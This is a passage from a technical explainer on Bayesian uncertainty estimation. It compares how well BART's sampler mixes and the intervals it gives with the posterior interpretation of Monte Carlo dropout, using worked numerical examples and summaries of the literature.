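The theorems use a slightly modified sampler and inputs limited to a fixed set of values, so Tan and colleagues also tested the usual sampler on four real datasets and two simulated ones. They ran eight chains on 200 to 10,000 observations (up to 5,000 for the smallest dataset), discarded 1,000 iterations and kept 10,000. They measured mixing with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when the chains agree, and values above 1.1 conventionally mean they have not mixed. At 1.1, the variance of the chain averages is about a fifth of the variance within a chain.

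With default settings, the statistic rose with n on all six datasets, though by very different amounts. A high value doesn't always mean that the chains disagree much. Ronen and colleagues found a value of 1.74 on 116,640 breast tumour records, although the chains' prediction errors differed by at most 0.1%. Like Tan and colleagues, they calculated the statistic from each draw's error over a whole test set. Chains can have the same overall error and still disagree about f(x) at particular inputs.

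One remedy is to raise the temperature T, so that the likelihood is raised to the power 1/T when deciding whether to accept a new tree. A barrier that would multiply the probability by 1/√n then multiplies it by n^(−1/(2T)). With 10,000 observations, this factor is 0.01 at T = 1 and 0.22 at T = 3. Tan and colleagues tried temperatures of 2 and 3 and a schedule that fell from 3 to 1. All three reduced the rise in the mixing statistic, the schedule most, and coverage moved closer to 95%. The default temperature often gave the smallest prediction error, but there were exceptions, especially with the most data.

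Better exploration may not explain all of the gain in coverage. At a constant temperature above 1, the chain samples from a different distribution that spreads more widely over the possible trees, which may also widen the intervals. For the real datasets, Tan and colleagues measured the coverage of prediction intervals for new outcomes, because the true function is unknown. Noise makes up much of the width of those intervals and can hide a posterior variance that is far too small. The two simulated datasets provide a direct test of the credible intervals.

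Increasing the number of trees from 10 to 500 also reduced the rise in the mixing statistic, but Tan and colleagues call the effect on coverage "highly ambiguous". In the 2024 version of the paper, they had found a clearer benefit with very small models. They simulated a function with five additive components and fitted 1 to 10 trees to between 10,000 and 100,000 observations. Coverage of the true function kept rising after the fifth tree, although five trees are enough to represent the function. More trees therefore improve coverage when there are only a few, but there is no such clear gain around the default of 200.

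When Tan and colleagues raised the burn-in from 1,000 iterations to 5,000 or 10,000, the mixing statistic sometimes got worse and coverage seemed to fall. They think each chain stays near its own solution, so a longer burn-in removes the early draws, which vary more, without bringing the chains together. Restricting the sampler to birth and death moves made little difference to coverage, so the standard moves that change or swap splitting rules, which Pratola's basic sampler lacked, do little to improve it.

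Running several chains and pooling their draws is a simpler remedy. In another 2024 experiment, Tan and colleagues divided a total of 1,000 draws among 1, 2, 5 or 10 chains, each with its own burn-in of 5,000 iterations. Using more chains improved coverage and reduced errors, and the gain increased with the number of observations. If each chain had explored the whole posterior, dividing the draws would have made no difference.

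Pooling works because it restores some of the disagreement between sets of trees. In the worked example from the first section, the true value was 3.0, the prediction 2.6 and the posterior variance 0.04, so the 95% interval just missed the truth. Suppose four chains each have a variance of 0.04 but centre on 2.3, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9. The variance of the centres is 0.05, so the pooled variance is 0.09 and an approximate 95% interval runs from 2.0 to 3.2, which includes 3.0. If the miss came instead from a prior that smooths off a peak in f, all four chains would centre near 2.6 and pooling would barely change the interval. Running several chains therefore also helps to distinguish a stuck sampler from a wrong posterior.

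### What the concentration theorems promise

Several theorems describe how BART's exact posterior behaves as data accumulate. Ročková and Saha proved in 2019 that the posterior concentrates around the true function at nearly the best possible rate if the prior gives less weight to deep trees as n grows. Linero and Yang proved a similar result for a smoothed version of BART. Ronen and colleagues point out that all such results assume one can sample from the posterior.

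McCartan and Huang (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, say the error typically shrinks like n^(−α/(2α+p)), where n is the number of data points, p is the number of inputs and α measures the smoothness of the function. For α = 1, which roughly means that the function has a limited slope, the rate is n^(−1/3) with one input and n^(−1/12) with ten. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as much data with one input and 4,096 times as much with ten. If only a few inputs matter, some versions of BART achieve the faster rate for that smaller number.

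Concentration means that almost all the posterior probability ends up within some constant multiple of this shrinking distance from f. Because the constant can be large, a posterior can concentrate and still give intervals that miss f. Suppose the posterior at x is centred 3s from the truth, where s is its standard deviation and shrinks at the optimal rate. Nearly all the probability lies within 6s of the truth, so the posterior concentrates as the theorems require. But a 95% interval reaches only 1.96s from its centre, so it misses the truth at every sample size. This can happen because methods that achieve the optimal rate balance bias against variance, so the bias need not become negligible compared with the standard deviation.

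The same difficulty arises in regression with splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. *Supremum Norm Posterior Contraction and Credible Sets for Nonparametric Multivariate Regression* (2014) proves concentration and coverage results for them. Adequate coverage across the whole function requires enlarging the natural credible region by some factor, and a large enough constant is sufficient if the noise is normal.

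McCartan and Huang tested BART under favourable conditions, drawing the true functions from a distribution closely matched to BART's own prior, and still concluded that proper coverage would need better tuning of the model's settings. They also prove a faster convergence rate, close to n^(−1/3) for any number of inputs, for functions of a certain smoothness. But the result concerns only the average prediction, and they state that it doesn't guarantee anything about uncertainty.

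### The Gaussian process limit and inputs outside the data

In that test, McCartan and Huang used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. They prove that BART's prior converges to a Gaussian process as the number of trees goes to infinity. The proof is for symmetric trees, in which all nodes at the same level share one splitting rule. In their experiments, making the trees symmetric hardly changed the accuracy of large models.

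The covariance between the function values at two inputs x and x′ has a simple form:

Cov(f(x), f(x′)) = prior variance × probability that a random tree puts x and x′ in the same leaf

Two houses that nearly always share a leaf have nearly the same f, so data on one are informative about the other.

This formula also explains why BART's variance stops growing at the edge of the data. Suppose there are two inputs that each run from 0 to 1, the training data stop at 0.75 in both, and each tree has two levels of splits. If the cut points can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each split separates (0.75, 0.75) from (1, 1) with probability 0.25. The two points share a leaf with probability 0.75² ≈ 0.56, which is also their correlation. Knowing f exactly at (0.75, 0.75), with no other data, would still leave the variance at (1, 1) at 1 − 0.56² ≈ 68% of the prior variance. With BART's own cut points,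 the two points always share a leaf, so their correlation is 1 and their variances are equal.

BART's predictions also stay flat beyond the range of the training data, so the error can keep growing while the variance does not. In the earlier example of a house 150 square metres larger than any in the training data, BART's prediction would be about 150,000 too low if the true average price rose by 1,000 per extra square metre.

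McCartan and Huang tested whether BART's uncertainty grows away from the data. They simulated 400 noisy observations on the square [0, 0.75]², with the true function drawn from the limiting Gaussian process, and computed the posterior standard deviation over the full square [0, 1]². It grew with distance from the data for the Gaussian process but did not increase outside the data for BART with 75 trees. They also fitted models with 75 or 250 random trees, drawn once from the prior and then held fixed, so that only the leaf values were learned. With either number of trees, uncertainty grew outside the data, as in the Gaussian process, when the cut points were drawn from the whole range [0, 1], and stayed flat, as in BART, when they were drawn from [0, 0.75].

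Within the range of the data, the fixed trees gave uncertainty estimates similar to BART's, which seems to conflict with Pratola's finding that fixing the trees loses about half the uncertainty. The difference probably comes from how the trees were generated. Large sets of trees drawn at random from the prior all imply nearly the same covariance, so fixing one set loses little uncertainty. Pratola's trees had adapted closely to 5,000 observations with little noise, and other sets that fitted equally well gave different predictions, so fixing one set left out that variation. Agreement with BART is also weaker evidence than agreement with the exact posterior, because BART's sampler may not have mixed.

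Letting the cut points extend past the data would make BART's variance grow there. But across several sample sizes and noise levels, McCartan and Huang found that random-tree models with the wider range of cut points had shorter intervals and lower coverage on average than those that split only within the observed range.

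## How does Monte Carlo dropout produce a variance, and is it a Bayesian posterior?

BART has a well-defined posterior, although its sampler may explore only part of it. Monte Carlo dropout samples are easy to draw, but researchers disagree about whether they come from a posterior.

A neural network computes its prediction in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. For regression, this is often half the average squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

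loss = (1/N) Σ ½(yₙ − ŷₙ)² + λ‖M‖²

Here N is the number of training cases, ŷₙ is the prediction for case n, M stands for the weights, ‖M‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ, the weight decay, sets the strength of the penalty.

In each training pass, dropout keeps each unit on with probability p, the keep probability, and otherwise sets its output to zero. This reduces overfitting because no unit can depend on another being present. After training, all units are usually left on and the weights are multiplied by p, which gives a single prediction. Monte Carlo dropout instead keeps dropout on at prediction time and makes T passes for each input.

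### The variational argument

Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argue in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that ordinary dropout training already performs approximate Bayesian inference, so that each random pass uses a draw from an approximate posterior. The full derivation is in their appendix of the same title (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015). It starts from a Gaussian process and approximates the covariance with a finite number of hidden units, which turns the process into a neural network with random weights.

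Given all the random weights ω, the model assumes that the outcome is normally distributed around the network's output ŷ(x, ω) with variance 1/τ, where τ is the precision. The prior on the first layer's weights is normal with mean zero and variance 1/l², where l is the length-scale. A small l allows large weights, which let the function change quickly.

The exact posterior over ω is too complicated to compute. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, q. Closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Minimising the divergence between q and the posterior is equivalent to minimising

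−E_q[log probability of the data given ω] + KL(q, prior)

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani choose a family of distributions q that reproduces dropout. In each draw from q, the weights in M that leave a given unit are either all kept, with probability p, or all set to zero. Each pattern of zeros, or mask, gives one draw. Optimisation can change M but not the form of the randomness.

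With normal noise, the first term for one training case is (τ/2)(yₙ − ŷₙ)² plus a constant, averaged over masks. Training estimates the average with a single random mask per case, which is exactly what dropout does. The second term is approximately (p l²/2)‖M‖² plus a constant. Dividing everything by τN gives

(1/N) Σ ½(yₙ − ŷₙ)² + (p l²/(2Nτ))‖M‖²

This is the dropout loss with λ = p l²/(2Nτ). Solving for the precision gives

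τ = p l²/(2Nλ)

The argument requires dropout before every layer of weights. Gal and Ghahramani note that image networks usually apply it only before the last layer. Each of the other weights then has a single fixed value, so the variation between passes reflects no uncertainty about them.

### From passes to a predictive variance

The predictive variance is the variance of the T outputs plus 1/τ. Suppose five passes for the house in the earlier example give 2.2, 2.8, 2.5, 3.1 and 2.4. Their mean, 2.6, is the prediction. The dropout variance is their average squared distance from the mean, (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.04)/5 = 0.10. If 1/τ is 0.5, the predictive variance is 0.60. An approximate 95% interval then extends 1.52 on either side of the prediction, compared with 0.62 without 1/τ.

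Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes for their plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Ten may be enough for the mean, but if the outputs are roughly normal, a variance estimated from 10 passes has a standard error of nearly half its value. The passes are independent, so they need no burn-in and can run in parallel.

The noise variance is 1/τ = 2Nλ/(p l²), and none of the quantities on the right-hand side measures the noise. With 1,000 training cases, p = 0.9, l = 1 and λ = 0.000225, the variance is 0.5. Doubling λ doubles it, and halving l quadruples it. Without weight decay (λ = 0), the formula gives a noise variance of zero, however noisy the data are.

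In practice, the analyst can try several values of τ, keep the one that gives the best predictions on held-out data, and use the formula to derive λ from it. This gives a sensible estimate of the overall noise level. But the estimate is the same for all inputs, and it also includes error in the fitted function that the dropout variance misses, because prediction error on held-out data includes every kind of error. BART's σ² has the same weakness.

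Differences in convention can make the noise variance wrong. If the software minimises the squared error without the factor ½, the correct formula is τ = p l²/(Nλ), and the original formula gives twice the correct noise variance. Some papers use p for the dropout rate, which is 1 − p in the notation here. If the dropout rate is 0.1, inserting 0.1 instead of 0.9 into the formula makes the noise variance nine times too large.

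The dropout variance itself has a simple form when only the last hidden layer uses dropout and the output is a plain sum. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, derives the covariance of the weights for such a linear model. If unit k contributes cₖ to the prediction, and the software divides the kept contributions by p to preserve the average, then

dropout variance = ((1 − p)/p) Σ cₖ²

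Suppose p = 0.9 and the prediction is 2.6. If 100 units contribute 0.026 each, the variance is 0.0075. If 10 units contribute 0.26 each, the variance is 0.075, ten times as large, because fewer units make up the same sum. The number of training cases near x and the noise there affect this variance only through the contributions learned in training, whereas both appear directly in the variance formula for BART's leaves.

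### The 2016 evidence

Gal and Ghahramani first demonstrated the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the first part of the series and had them predict the rest. At a point far beyond the training data, a ReLU network with ordinary dropout predicted 0, the average of the centred data, and gave no measure of uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout, the same network's prediction was still wrong, but its standard deviation increased with distance from the data. None of the models reproduced the periodic pattern in the data.

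The result depended on the non-linear function in the units. With TanH, which levels off for large inputs, the standard deviation stayed bounded and was so small that the plot showed eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. Gal and Ghahramani explain that different functions correspond to Gaussian processes with different covariances. The dropout rate mattered less in this test, as TanH networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty by the end of training. All of this evidence came from looking at plots. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) later examined gaps in the data and extrapolation on simple regression problems, and found the uncertainty estimates unreliable.

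The second test compared dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets, with between 308 and 515,345 cases. Dropout had the best test log-likelihood on all ten. It also had the lowest or tied-lowest root mean squared error on every dataset except a small one on yachts. Some of the differences in error were small. On Boston house prices, the error was 2.97 for dropout and 3.01 for probabilistic backpropagation, the stronger competitor, with standard errors of about 0.19. The gap was clearer on concrete strength, at 5.23 against 5.67, with standard errors of about 0.1.

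These scores are weak evidence about the dropout variance. The networks mostly had 50 hidden units and dropout rates of 0.05 or 0.005. At the lower rate, 78% of passes leave every hidden unit on, so most outputs are nearly identical and 1/τ must provide most of the predictive variance. Gal and Ghahramani tuned τ on validation log-likelihood, and a well-chosen constant variance can score well without showing which predictions are poor. On the Boston data, removing dropout lowered the log-likelihood from −2.46 to −2.59, but part of that loss came from less accurate predictions.

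The amount of training also had a large effect. On a dataset of building energy efficiency, dropout's log-likelihood was 0.05 better than probabilistic backpropagation's. When Gal and Ghahramani trained the dropout network ten times as long, with the same τ, its log-likelihood improved by a further 0.27.

### A second output for the noise

Like BART's original σ², a constant 1/τ cannot describe noise that changes with the input. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the network a second output that estimates the noise variance at each input. In one application, estimating the distance to objects in an image, they expect much less certain predictions for a featureless wall than for a highly textured scene.

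Nobody has to supply the correct noise variances, because the network learns them from the ordinary outcomes. For a prediction ŷₙ and a noise variance σₙ², the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, averaged over the cases:

(1/N) Σ [ (yₙ − ŷₙ)²/(2σₙ²) + ½ log σₙ² ]

A larger variance reduces the first term of the loss and increases the second. If the prediction is off by 2, the loss is 2.00 for a variance of 1, 1.19 for a variance of 4 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, which is 4 here. Over many similar cases, the best variance is their average squared error, which includes systematic error in the prediction as well as noise.

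In practice, the network outputs sₙ = log σₙ², because any value of sₙ gives a positive variance and the loss never divides by zero. The factor exp(−sₙ) in front of the squared error gives noisy cases less weight, as the factor 1/s²(x) does in heteroscedastic BART. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation.

They then keep dropout on at prediction time. Each pass gives a prediction and a noise variance, and the total is

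Var(y) ≈ variance of the T predictions + average of the T noise variances

The table adds invented noise outputs to the five passes above.

| Pass | Prediction | s | Noise variance, exp(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | −0.92 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.8 | −0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.80 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 3.1 | −0.43 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2.4 | −0.80 | 0.45 |

The predictions again have a variance of 0.10, and the noise variances average 0.50, so the predictive variance is 0.60. This is the law of total variance, with dropout passes in place of posterior draws. Both parts can vary between inputs, whereas with 1/τ only the first can. The second output doesn't change the meaning of the first part, which still depends on what the passes represent.

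### An undefined divergence

The posterior interpretation is still the usual one. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes each pass as a sample from an approximate posterior. So does *Factorized axis convolutional gated recurrent unit with dynamic adaptive pooling* (2026), a paper on predicting how long rolling bearings will last.

One objection is that training has no "closest" q to find. The distribution q puts all its probability on isolated points, since the weights leaving a unit are either at their trained values or zero. The normal prior is continuous and gives every single point a probability of zero, so the KL divergence between the two, which training is supposed to minimise, is not defined.

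To avoid this problem, Gal and Ghahramani replaced each point with a very narrow normal distribution. The divergence goes to infinity as the standard deviation goes to zero, so they fixed the standard deviation at about 10⁻³³, roughly the limit of a computer's precision. The term that causes the problem is then a large constant that does not affect the weights. In his thesis, Gal instead proposes restricting the weights to the finite set of numbers that a computer can represent.

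In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) prove that both remedies lead to the same limit once a term that grows to infinity is subtracted. They call this limit the quasi-KL divergence. Dropout training already follows its gradients with respect to the weights, so training needs no change. But Hron et al. leave open whether minimising this divergence gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

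Unlike ordinary variational inference, the limit also gives no lower bound on the log probability of the data under the model. Analysts often use such a bound to choose settings like l and τ without held-out data. Hron and colleagues suggest that its absence may explain why people have to tune these settings for dropout on validation data.

*Deep Insights* contains evidence for this. With the narrow normal distributions, maximising the bound over l would make l so large that the model ignores the data. The chapter also compares the objective with test log-likelihood at different dropout rates, using networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. With τ set to 20 or 50, the objective and test log-likelihood rose and fell together. With τ = 10, the objective was better at a dropout rate of 0.5 than without dropout, but the test log-likelihood was worse.

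### A spread fixed in advance

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of q. They fitted a model with ten weights, for which they could compute the exact posterior. Dropout can represent only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions in this model, one for each mask. The true function was not among them, so dropout gave it zero probability. The KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite for dropout and between 0.8 and 4.2 for five approximations based on normal distributions.

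The infinite value is weaker evidence than it looks, because any distribution on a finite set of points has an infinite divergence from a continuous posterior, even if the two have the same mean and variance.

Their other, more serious argument is that the points are always the trained weights with some set to zero, so the data determine M but have no separate influence on the spread around it. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the approximate posterior has many peaks, but according to Le Folgoc and colleagues, these are an artefact of the design and would appear even if the true posterior had only one.

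Under Monte Carlo dropout, a weight with trained value m equals m with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is pm and its standard deviation is m√(p(1 − p)), which is √((1 − p)/p) times the mean. With p = 0.9, the standard deviation is always one third of the mean. A weight with mean 2 therefore has a standard deviation of 0.67, whether the data determine it to within 0.1 or hardly at all. A weight with a trained value near zero has almost no spread, even if the data leave it very uncertain.

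Defenders can reply that every practical approximation for neural networks is crude, and that the dropout rate can be adjusted to the data. *Deep Insights* recommends searching over the dropout rate to find the epistemic uncertainty and over the weight decay to find the aleatoric uncertainty. This makes the scale of the dropout variance depend on the data, but a single rate changes the relative spread of all the weights together and cannot make one weight more certain than another. The search also uses validation log-likelihood, which measures only the fit of the total predictive distribution. A higher dropout rate with a smaller 1/τ may therefore score about as well as the reverse, although the two divide the variance between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty very differently.

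### Dropout as a prior

*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth, 2019) puts the random zeros into the prior instead of the posterior. If a weight with a normal prior is multiplied by a random number that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the product is zero with probability 1 − p and normal otherwise. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior and use it to select variables. In a dropout network, all the weights leaving a unit share the same 0 or 1, so the prior represents a belief that some units are unnecessary. The equivalence between dropout noise and this prior is exact and holds for any architecture.

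In this interpretation, training searches for a single best set of weights, using a lower bound on their posterior density averaged over masks. The passes at prediction time combine these fixed weights with masks drawn from the prior. A real posterior would give more probability to the masks that fit the data. If the network cannot fit the data without a certain unit, the posterior would almost always keep that unit, but dropout that keeps each unit with probability p = 0.9 still switches it off in a tenth of the passes. The dropout variance therefore measures how much the prediction varies under a prior belief about which units are needed. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest the same interpretation.

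Nalisnick and colleagues consider a fixed dropout rate natural because a prior should not change as data arrive. They argue that the criticism that dropout's posterior does not narrow with more data therefore does not apply to their framework. This argument defends dropout as a training method, but it removes the reason for treating the spread of predictions across dropout passes as posterior uncertainty.

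They also gave more weight during training to the masks under which the data are more probable. This improved the test log-likelihood over the results Gal and Ghahramani had reported on six of seven datasets, although several of the gains were smaller than their standard errors.

### Dropout as a bootstrap or a noise test

The bootstrap measures how much a prediction depends on the particular training data by drawing new datasets from the original one, refitting the model to each, and computing the variance of the predictions. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (Gibson, 2025) suggests that dropout does this implicitly. Each weight reflects the training cases that shaped it, so switching it off is a little like leaving those cases out. If so, the dropout variance estimates how much the prediction would change with a different sample of data. Like a posterior variance,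 it would not include bias.

The argument is an analogy, and Gibson lists its limits. Independent random zeros do not capture the dependence between weights, and switching units off in a trained network is different from retraining it on other data. Gibson's experiment also suggests that dropout and the bootstrap are not interchangeable. On 5,000 records of California house prices, the 95% prediction intervals from dropout had 94.7% coverage, against 89.1% for a fast approximation to the bootstrap. The comparison is indirect, since the lower coverage may come from the approximation.

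The most modest interpretation, which needs no posterior, is that the variance measures how sensitive the output is to the noise dropout adds inside the network. Because the network is trained to give stable outputs on familiar inputs despite this noise, an unstable output may be a sign of an unfamiliar input. This is a reason to expect larger variances where errors are larger, but not to expect the two to match in size, since the analyst chooses the amount of noise.

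If this is right, other kinds of random noise should work about as well as random zeros. *Deep Insights* reports that dropout and multiplication by normally distributed noise gave similar predictive uncertainty, and that the non-linear function and the length-scale affected it much more than the type of noise did.

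## Does dropout variance shrink with more data and grow away from the data?

The posterior variance of a well-specified model falls with more data and is larger at inputs far from the training data. Dropout variance need not behave this way, because the data affect it only through the trained weights. The simplest example is a network with one weight, which we can solve by hand.

### One weight

Suppose that y = βx + ε and that the network predicts wxd/p, where w is its only weight and d is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p keeps the average prediction at wx. The average squared prediction is w²x²/p, so the squared-error loss, averaged over masks and training cases, is

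average of y² − 2w × (average of xy) + (w²/p) × (average of x²)

This is lowest at w = p × (average of xy)/(average of x²). The ratio of the two averages is the ordinary least-squares slope, which is close to β unless the data are scarce or very noisy, so training gives w ≈ pβ. The dropout variance is the average squared prediction minus the square of the average prediction:

w²x²/p − w²x² = p(1 − p)β²x²

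With p = 0.9, β = 2 and x = 1, the trained weight is 1.8. Each pass predicts 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.36. The sample size N and the noise variance don't appear in the formula and affect the result only through the error in the fitted slope, which is usually small.

In exact Bayesian regression with a flat prior, a noise variance of 1 and x² = 1 for every training case, the posterior variance at x = 1 is 1/N, where N is the number of observations. It falls from 0.1 with 10 observations to 0.0001 with 10,000, while the dropout variance stays at about 0.36.

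Dropout's error is also different because its average prediction is 1.8 instead of 2. The expected squared error of that prediction is about 0.12 with 10 observations and 0.04 with 10,000, so the dropout variance is three times too large in the first case and nine times too large in the second. The variance can also be too small. If β is zero and N is 10, it averages 0.009, less than a tenth of the exact posterior variance.

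Both the dropout variance and the exact posterior variance are proportional to x², so dropout correctly ranks this model's inputs by variance even though the sizes of its variances are wrong.

### More units

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, extend the calculation to K units that share the job of predicting a constant. If the outcomes average ȳ, the dropout variance after training is

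Kp(1 − p)ȳ²/(Kp − p + 1)²

With K = 1 and ȳ = 2, this is again 0.36. For large K, it is about (1 − p)ȳ²/(pK), the earlier formula for a sum of K equal contributions. A prediction of 4 has twice the standard deviation of a prediction of 2, however many observations support each.

They checked the formula by training 500 units on 3,200 outcomes with mean 10. With a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050. The measured variance was 0.058 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.076 when it was 10, although the variance of the sample mean, which is the real uncertainty here, is 100 times larger in the second dataset. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 had a much larger effect than the noise, increasing the measured variances to 0.214 and 0.249.

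In a small non-linear network, whether the last layer had an intercept mattered even more. Verdoja and Kyrki trained the network on 32,000 noisy outcomes whose average was 0.5 at every input. With an intercept, training set the network's weights to zero and the intercept to 0.5, so every pass gave the same output and the dropout variance was zero. Without one, the variance was constant and increased with the dropout rate. The linear network would also have zero variance with an intercept, even after ten observations.

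On noise-free functions, the spread again grew with the size of the output. Non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken this effect, so Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

### Duplicated data

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that duplicating the dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The result holds for any loss and any network architecture if the dropout rate is fixed, training finds the weights that minimise the objective, and the objective is the average loss over the training cases plus a penalty that doesn't depend on the number of cases. Duplicating every case doesn't change this objective, so the best weights stay the same, and because the dropout rate is fixed, the spread of the outputs does too. An exact posterior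 would narrow, because the copies would count as new evidence.

Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", since nobody gains information by copying a dataset. The assumption about the penalty is also open to challenge, because under the variational derivation of dropout the weight decay λ should be proportional to 1/N, and so should halve when the data double. Even with this scaling, the dropout variance doesn't shrink in the one-weight case. With a length-scale and noise variance of 1, it rises from 0.30 at N = 10 to 0.36 at N = 10,000, because the weaker penalty lets the weight grow.

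Experiments with non-linear networks and new data agree with the lemma. Osband and colleagues fitted a network with two hidden layers of 20 units to increasing amounts of data. The dropout distribution did not converge, while a bootstrap behaved much more reasonably. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes a similar test that Valdenegro-Toro ran in 2021 on a noisy sine curve. The uncertainty from dropout looked the same at all training set sizes, although it fell with more data in a classification problem. The uncertainty from an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks, clearly fell in both problems.

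If the spread never narrows, an agent that uses it to make decisions keeps making mistakes. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options worth 2.0 and 2.2, has a one-weight network for each, and picks the option with the higher value in a single random pass. With p = 0.9, it chooses the worse option about 9.5% of the time, mostly because dropout has set the better one's value to zero. That rate stays the same even after a million choices. Osband and colleagues prove for a similar problem that the total loss from wrong choices grows in proportion to the number of choices, whereas with a reasonable posterior it grows only logarithmically.

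### Learning the dropout rate

Defenders of dropout can reply that the rate should not be fixed. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a problem, because the network can then reduce its dropout variance only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. They instead learn a rate for each layer from the data.

The variational objective already contains a term that depends on the dropout rate, which matters only when the rate is not fixed. For a layer with K units, the term is −K × H/N, where H is the entropy of the random on/off switch and N is the number of data points. The entropy is highest at a dropout rate of 0.5, so the term pushes the rate towards 0.5. This push weakens as N grows, and the need to fit the data then pushes the rate towards zero. To make the rate trainable, Gal and colleagues replace the switch with a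 number between 0 and 1 that is nearly always very close to 0 or 1. This number changes smoothly with the rate, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust the rate along with the weights.

"Concrete Dropout" tested this by training networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on between 10 and 10,000 observations of y = 2x + 8 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The epistemic standard deviation fell as the data increased, and the estimated noise standard deviation approached the true value of 1. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 in every layer and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 at 10,000 observations. In a second test, a network predicted the motion of a cart balancing a pendulum, and both the learned rates and the epistemic uncertainty fell as the agent collected more episodes.

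Learned dropout rates, unlike a fixed rate, therefore make the variance shrink with more data, but not necessarily at the right speed. In the one-weight example with 10 observations, the objective is lowest at a dropout rate below one in ten million, because switching off the only weight makes the fit very poor. The dropout variance is then practically zero, although the exact posterior variance is 0.1.

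With a wide layer, the error goes the other way. Suppose 1,024 units contribute equally to a prediction of 8, the value of the test function at x = 0. By the same calculation, the best dropout rate is just under 0.5 with 10 observations and about 0.33 with 10,000, close to the rates that Gal and colleagues found. The dropout variance then falls from about 0.06 to 0.03, while the exact posterior variance of a straight line, averaged over the data, falls from 0.2 to 0.0002. This calculation covers one layer and their network had three, but it shows that how fast the variance shrinks depends heavily on the network's width. Osband and colleagues similarly object that Monte Carlo dropout has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or on its error relative to exact Bayesian inference.

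The learned dropout rates also did not consistently improve predictions. On nine standard regression datasets, they gave a higher test log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four and a lower one on five, even after the noise level was re-estimated at the end.

### Gaps between clusters of data

A learned rate applies to a whole layer, so it raises or lowers the dropout variance everywhere at once. Whether the variance grows away from the data depends on its shape across inputs. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, the dropout variance is a convex function of the input. On a graph of the variance, the curve between any two points therefore never rises above the straight line joining them.

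The proof starts from the earlier formula for the dropout variance,

((1 − p)/p) Σ cₖ(x)²

where cₖ(x) is the average contribution of unit k. Below some threshold, the unit is off and contributes nothing. Above it, the contribution is a linear function of x. The square of such a function is flat at zero and then curves upwards, so it is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

Suppose the training data form two clusters, around x = −1 and x = 1, and the dropout variance is 0.01 at the first and 0.03 at the second. At x = 0, the variance can be at most 0.02, even if the network has no data there and the true function has a peak. The proof holds for all weights and dropout rates, so a better optimiser, another prior or more training can't remove the restriction. Foong and colleagues confirmed this by training a network directly to reproduce a variance that peaks in the middle. The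 variance it learned was convex and almost constant, too low in the middle and too high on either side.

A convex variance can be correct. Exact Bayesian regression with a straight line also has one, because two clusters of data are enough to determine the line between them. Foong and colleagues therefore checked whether exact inference gives neural networks a larger variance between clusters. They placed two clusters of data in a two-dimensional input space and used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior of a network with 50 hidden units. They also computed the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process. The two posteriors were almost indistinguishable, and both had markedly larger variance between the clusters than at them. The dropout network was as confident between the clusters as near the data.

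The restriction arises because the masks are independent. Functions can fit both clusters and still vary between them only if changes in one weight offset changes in another at the data. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, held a network's input weights fixed and gave its output weights an exact posterior, including correlations. The variance then rose in the gap between the clusters.

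Convexity allows the dropout variance to grow beyond the outermost data, where BART's variance stays flat. Consistent with this, a ReLU network's dropout standard deviation increased with distance from the data in the carbon dioxide example. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) also reports that the predictive variance of a dropout network with two hidden layers changed outside the interval that held most of the data.

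### When dropout also applies to the inputs

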